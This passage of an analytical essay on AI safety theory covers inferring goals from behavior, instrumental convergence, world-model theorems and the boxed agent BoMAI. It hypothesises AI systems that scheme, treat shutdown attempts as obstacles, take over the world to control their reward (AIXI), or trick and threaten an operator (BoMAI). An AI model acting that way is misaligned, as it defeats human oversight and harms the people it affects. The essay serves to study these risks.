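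The dispute was still going on in 2026. A reader of *Counting arguments in AI safety* objected that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any space of possible minds, unless someone built a preference for them into the description. The essay's writer replied by analogy that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse might produce one with legs, yet evolution easily produced legs. The writer accepts that counting gives some evidence, but considers it weaker the less the count reflects how people actually train AI systems.

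This seems right. If friendly goals are a small share of possible goals, something has to make training select them, which is a reason to ask what that would be. But we can't infer from the small share how strongly a particular training process selects for them.

### What behavior reveals about goals

If we can't infer an agent's goals from how it came about, perhaps we can infer them from what it does. A frog that snaps at flies might want flies or small black dots, an example Belrose and Pope take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. They regard talk of goals as a way of summarizing patterns of behavior, so they think there is no fact beyond its behavior about what the frog wants. An experimenter could still test whether the frog also snaps at black pellets.

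Even if we know an agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every possible situation, we cannot infer its goals from the policy alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) describe an agent as a combination of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's skills and biases. An observer sees only the policy. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

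Suppose Ana always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three readings fit.

| Reading | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes tea | 1 | 0 | Takes what she values more |
| She likes coffee | 0 | 1 | Takes what she values less |
| She doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever its value |

A friend who wants to please Ana should bring tea if she chooses what she values more, coffee if she chooses what she values less, and needn't bring either if she chooses tea only out of habit. Further tests don't show which explanation is right. If Ana switches to coffee when the tea is salty, she may dislike salty tea. But she may also love it and still take what she values less, or her habit may have an exception for salt.

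The friend can't guarantee a small loss by choosing a cautious plan either. Suppose Ana's possible results range from 0 to 10 by one reward function, and the friend's plan gives her 4. If that function is right, she loses 6 compared with the best plan. If the opposite function is right, the best result is the one scored 0, so she loses 4. The two losses add up to 10 whatever the plan, so at least one of them is 5 or more. For any plan, then, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

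### Why simplicity does not settle it

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a preference for simple explanations favors the strange readings of Ana's behavior, although it usually helps with no-free-lunch problems. Applying a planner to a reward function gives the policy, so a full description of the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.

But some empty readings are hardly longer than that minimum. We can take the policy and add that she values nothing and always follows it. We could instead add that she values doing whatever the policy prescribes and always does what she values most, or that she hates doing what it prescribes and always does what she values least. Each reading needs only a few extra instructions.

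A reading that people would accept seems to need much more, including how strongly each bias affects Ana's choices. One example is *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much she will pay for something. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and a full reading has to include one of these views. Mindermann and Armstrong present this part of the argument as a conjecture, not a theorem.

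Some critics reply that the shortest description of Ana's policy might calculate what she would do from her real goals and biases. The true reading would then be about as short as that description, and the empty readings would have no real advantage. This is a reasonable objection to the conjecture, but simplicity would still be a poor guide to Ana's goals. For any reading, we can reverse every value and also reverse how the planner uses values. The two reversals cancel, so the policy stays the same, and the description grows by only a few bits. Judging by simplicity, we could barely distinguish what Ana wants from its exact opposite, and a change of reference machine could reverse a difference that small.

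Ana's behavior is still predictable, because all three readings describe the same policy. Similarly, someone who knows the whole policy of an AI system knows whether it would resist shutdown, whatever its goals are. But the readings predict different behavior when the planner changes. If Ana gets better at choosing what she values, she will keep drinking tea on the first reading but switch to coffee on the second. Likewise, two accounts of an AI system's goals can predict the same behavior now but different behavior after further training makes the system more capable.

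### Assumptions that rule readings out

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree with each other. From this, Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. If we assume that people usually succeed at easy choices, we can reject the reading on which Ana likes coffee. If we also assume that people are mostly sincere about their tastes, and Ana says she enjoys tea, we can reject the reading on which she doesn't care.

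These assumptions differ from the ones we make for prediction. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* describes attributing preferences to people as a stance we take to satisfy those preferences, not to predict behavior better. A programmer takes such a stance when she trains a filter to remove clickbait. Clickbait is roughly what people click on but would rather not have seen, so click records alone cannot identify it, and she has to label examples using her own sense of what people want.

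Her labels will mostly be good, because she is human and people resemble one another. Applying the same assumptions to an AI system is riskier. We would be assuming that the system usually succeeds at easy choices and that it is sincere about its aims. We can test the first assumption on tasks with a known aim, but the second would be false for a schemer.

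## Whether general ability and convergent goals have the same source

The case for convergent goals has so far depended on which goals agents are likely to have, but another argument starts from what agents can do. If every successful learner relies on regularities in its world, an agent that is good at achieving many different goals must rely on something those goals have in common. One thing many goals have in common is that money, energy and survival help an agent achieve them.

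### The argument from common means

tailcalled (2022), in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, a post on LessWrong, introduces the argument with an arithmetic test. Someone who works out 2 + 2 and 3 × 2 does well if each correct answer earns a point, and badly if each correct answer loses one. If both marking schemes are equally likely, she scores zero on average. In real life, correct arithmetic is useful far more often than incorrect arithmetic, so the skill helps with many tasks. tailcalled thinks that general intelligence consists of such widely useful skills, and that gaining power, which includes gaining resources, is another step that many tasks share. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

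1. An agent can be good at many goals only if some knowledge, skills or resources serve many goals.
2. The world contains such common means.
3. So a generally capable agent is one that has learned to use them.

If general intelligence and instrumental convergence have the same source in this way, it may be impossible to build an AI that has one without the other. The commenter leogao agrees with the post and expects that most attempts to make AI safe by avoiding convergence will fail, because they would also remove what makes AI useful.

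The first premise is false for an agent that stores a separate solution for every goal. A group of a thousand specialists can handle a thousand goals even if their trades have nothing in common, but they would be no better than beginners at a new goal. The premise is more plausible for an agent that learns new tasks quickly, since whatever lets it do so must be useful for the new task as well as for earlier ones.

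Some means even serve opposite goals. Suppose each question on the test offers one right answer and one wrong answer. Someone who knows that right answers lose points needs arithmetic as much as someone who knows they earn points, because she has to work out which answer to avoid. A person's scores under the two marking schemes cancel out only if she answers the same way under both.

There is good evidence for the second premise, though no theorem implies it. Goldblum and colleagues found that many real data sets share structure that one network can exploit, and tailcalled adds that image networks are widely useful because of how light interacts with the world.

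The conclusion follows, but it is only about using common means, which vary widely. Arithmetic, for example, is a common means that an agent can learn without taking anything from anyone. To conclude that general agents seek power, we would also have to show that their abilities depend on shared resources, and that the agents pursue these resources as well as being able to use them.

### Shared patterns and shared resources

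Logan Zoellner, another commenter, argues that intelligence comes from a preference for simplicity, not from instrumental convergence. Factoring large integers and winning at Go have no subgoals in common, and a program on an idealized computer has no real-world resources to acquire. But a learner that prefers simple patterns, such as AIXI, would do better at both tasks than one without that preference.

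tailcalled replies that Go and factoring programs are indeed very different, as one would expect if the tasks share little. The common parts are within Go, where patterns such as the "ladder" come up in many games. Both tasks also need computing power. And a program that first determined which task it faced, then ran the right specialist, would beat AIXI.

The last point doesn't answer Zoellner, because someone has to supply the specialists. A learner that has to find them itself needs an inductive bias that covers both tasks. On any real machine, both tasks use computing power, but that doesn't explain why one learner can master both, since doubling the speed of a program that only plays Go doesn't help it factor numbers.

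Two imaginary worlds show that tasks can share patterns without sharing useful resources, and the reverse. In the first, a prisoner gets a new pencil puzzle each day and keeps nothing from the day before except what she has learned. Each puzzle follows a simple rule, so a preference for simple rules makes her good at many kinds of puzzle, but she has no resources to accumulate. In the second, each thing anyone could want is locked in its own safe with a random PIN. More time helps with any safe, so time is a convergent means, but once someone knows that PINs open safes, nothing else they learn will improve their ability to open them.

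So there can be general ability without convergent resources, or convergent resources with almost no general ability. In the actual world the two are connected because both depend on the world being regular. For example, money helps with many goals only because people will go on accepting it, and an agent needs an inductive bias to expect that they will. But regularity is too broad a source for us to infer general ability from convergent resources, or the reverse.

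tailcalled uses "instrumental convergence" for methods of thought, such as multiplying large matrices, as well as for aims. Some other LessWrong users prefer to keep the term for aims, and describe what capable reasoners share as a tendency towards roughly Bayesian thinking. The distinction matters because people can share a method without losing it. If one agent learns long division, everyone else can still use it, but an agent that takes all the electricity leaves none for others. Evidence that capable systems arrive at similar methods is therefore not evidence that they will compete for the same resources.

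### Competent agents must have a model of the world

Knowing what leads to what helps achieve a great many goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have this knowledge. Their agents take goals as instructions, such as "reach the kitchen, then open the door". The *depth* of a goal is its number of stages. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ for goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving each one is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

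A *world model*, in their sense, is an estimate of each probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that anyone who can give the agent goals and see how it acts can work out P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, we offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70 percent of pushes. We ask it either to press button A and then get at most k openings in 100 pushes, or to press button B and then get more than k. The best robot presses B when k is small and A when k is large. It switches at k = 70, so we can infer that the door opens about 70 percent of the time.

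The choices of a much worse robot reveal nearly as much. If δ is ½, the robot may bet on the less likely result only when that result is at least half as likely as the other, so it can press the wrong button only when k is between 68 and 71. The general formula gives a looser bound. Each push counts as two stages and the button as one, so n is 201 and the error is guaranteed to be at most 6.5 percentage points.

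Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe all of them, and that the probabilities never change. They also assume the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes permanent shutdown and every other irreversible loss, so the theorem does not cover the box with the lamp, where the agent cannot undo its first press. The choices that matter most in arguments about power are often irreversible too.

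Depth is also essential. Richens and colleagues prove that one can't infer anything about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average at deep ones.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires a low failure rate only on average. Nayebi also proves that, under an assumption that rules out unnecessary distinctions, any two agents that perform the same tasks nearly perfectly must distinguish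 the same situations, though they may encode them differently. Such agents converge in what they know, but only on distinctions that the tasks test.

An agent may also have to find out which environment it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that the agent's memory must then separate environments that require different actions. Suppose two towns have identical junctions, but the station is to the left in one and to the right in the other. Every good route passes through the junction, a wrong turn lowers the score by 10 points, and the agent always scores within 1 point of the best possible. If we ignore the discounting of later points, the agent's memory states at the two junctions can overlap by at most 20 percent.

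### Being able to gain power and pursuing it

General ability and power both concern achieving many different goals, but power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is a property of a situation, regardless of who is in it. A toddler who inherits a fortune is therefore in a more powerful position than a grandmaster in prison, despite having much less ability.

A world model lets an agent work out how to gain power, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to do so. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) treats separating learning how the world works from deciding what to do as a key step towards more general intelligence, because the same model can then serve new tasks. In the theorem, too, the goal comes from outside the agent. A competent agent has to do well whether someone tells it to collect every coin or to hand over its coins at once. An agent that kept its coins regardless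 of its instructions would fail at the second goal, so it would not meet the theorem's standard of competence.

Thorstad's distinction between useful means and means that agents are likely to pursue matters less once an agent has a fixed long-term goal. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that an agent can achieve difficult goals in a surprising world only if it keeps returning to its target whatever gets in the way. The post calls this behavior wanting, regardless of what goes on inside the system. Such a system would treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle to get around. The post adds that the target need not be the one the system's designers intended.

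This is a good reason to expect persistence from systems that complete long projects. But persistence can depend on the request. If a system finds good ways to get X when asked for X, and good ways to get Y when asked for Y, its skill doesn't commit it to either. A later reviewer of the post lists three ways such systems might be safe. A system might care more about acting with integrity than about reaching its target when the two conflict. Designers might shape its motivation so that it never finds turning against them attractive. Or people could stay involved in decisions and not build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own.

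An agent may need some power for its task, but not much. Erik Jenner, replying to tailcalled, gives the example of an AI that needs materials and computing power for experiments to develop nanotechnology. Killing everyone who might interfere would further raise its chance of success, but people who want the nanotechnology do not want that. tailcalled answers that designers should work out which kinds of power-seeking to limit, since an AI could build powerful infrastructure and still choose not to use it against people. On either view, an agent's need for commonly useful means does not determine how far it will go to get them.

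It also leaves open whether the agent will take those means from others. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) compares two chefs. One cares only about her cake, so she may as well take all the clean plates. The other bakes her cake for the restaurant, so she leaves plates and counter space for her colleagues, whose dishes serve the same end. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI whose goals are all instrumental, like the second chef's cake, so that it avoids interfering with whatever most agents need.

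A commenter objects that the chefs cooperate because they have the same final goal, and predicts that an AI with only instrumental goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply is that the AI would build these only where they didn't interfere with other goals, and would make them easy for others to use. That depends on designers successfully giving the AI such constraints. The chefs' knowledge that everyone needs plates does not by itself determine whether they share them.

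### Without inductive bias

An agent needs an inductive bias to pursue convergent means. Suppose the two switches on each box with a lamp are labeled A and B, and A lit the lamp in each of the first thousand boxes. An agent that gives equal weight to every possible sequence of wirings learns nothing from this about the next box. Whatever its goal, it expects the same reward from both switches, so it has no reason to choose A.

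Lighting the lamp is still best for most of the shuffled goals, but the agent can't tell which switch lights it. The no-free-lunch theorems therefore concern whether an agent can pursue convergent means. Whether those means are useful depends on the environment and the agent's goals.

The agent doesn't have to learn the relevant regularities itself. The chess program with random scores gained freedom of movement because its programmers had given it the rules of chess. A seedling grows towards the light because natural selection favoured plants that did. But an agent that has to learn about an unfamiliar world for itself can recognize a resource only by generalizing from what it has seen. A better inductive bias helps it do this, and would help it just as much to find its off switch if its goal were to be switched off.

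### An agent with no use for the outside world

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) proposes an alternative to AIXI, a general agent designed not to seek power over the outside world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) explains that AIXI would probably come to believe that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. AIXI would then take over the world to control that key if it could.

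The agent BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends, and any remaining steps earn nothing. BoMAI tries to maximize only the reward from the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until all the rewards for that episode are final, so no change outside could increase them. An episode can have many steps, so BoMAI still has to plan.

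BoMAI sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions for an episode, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero, and that in the long run BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They assume that BoMAI's prior gives some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy. For that assumption to be plausible, BoMAI has to consider so many hypotheses that nobody could run it in practice.

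BoMAI must also come to believe that outside power is useless to it. One hypothesis is that its reward is the number the operator enters, and another is that its reward is the number in a certain memory cell. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the two hypotheses fit the data equally well. But if BoMAI accepted the second, it might try to trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that would alter the memory. BoMAI can't choose between the hypotheses from the data alone, so its choice depends on its prior, as in the puzzle about where 0 goes.

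Cohen and colleagues therefore use a prior that penalizes hypotheses for the memory they need to predict what happens during an episode. A hypothesis that needs ℓ cells of memory gets a weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is ½, needing 20 extra cells divides a hypothesis's weight by about a million. A hypothesis on which rewards depend on how BoMAI's actions affect the outside world has to keep track of that world as well as the room, which should take more memory.

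They assume that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis of this dangerous kind needs more memory than the truth, and that nobody tampers with the computer. They then prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless hypotheses approaches 1 as β approaches 0. Their evidence for the memory assumption is slight. On a public leaderboard for learning agents, the successful programs for larger environments used more memory.

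The proof concerns only the long run. For BoMAI's earlier behavior, Cohen and colleagues offer informal arguments. One is that it will learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. BoMAI would still have reasons to seek influence inside the room. It could earn a high reward by making a wrong answer convincing, or threaten to cause damage outside. Cohen and colleagues think such threats would hardly be credible, because the operator could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving.

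If the assumptions hold, BoMAI is a counterexample to the claim that general ability always brings a pursuit of power over the world. Its ability and its lack of ambition both depend on its prior, but the lack of ambition also depends on its short-term goal and the sealed room. The drawback is that BoMAI cannot carry out long projects in the outside world itself, though it could still be useful. Cohen and colleagues imagine it learning enough about cancer to propose new treatments, which people would have to test.
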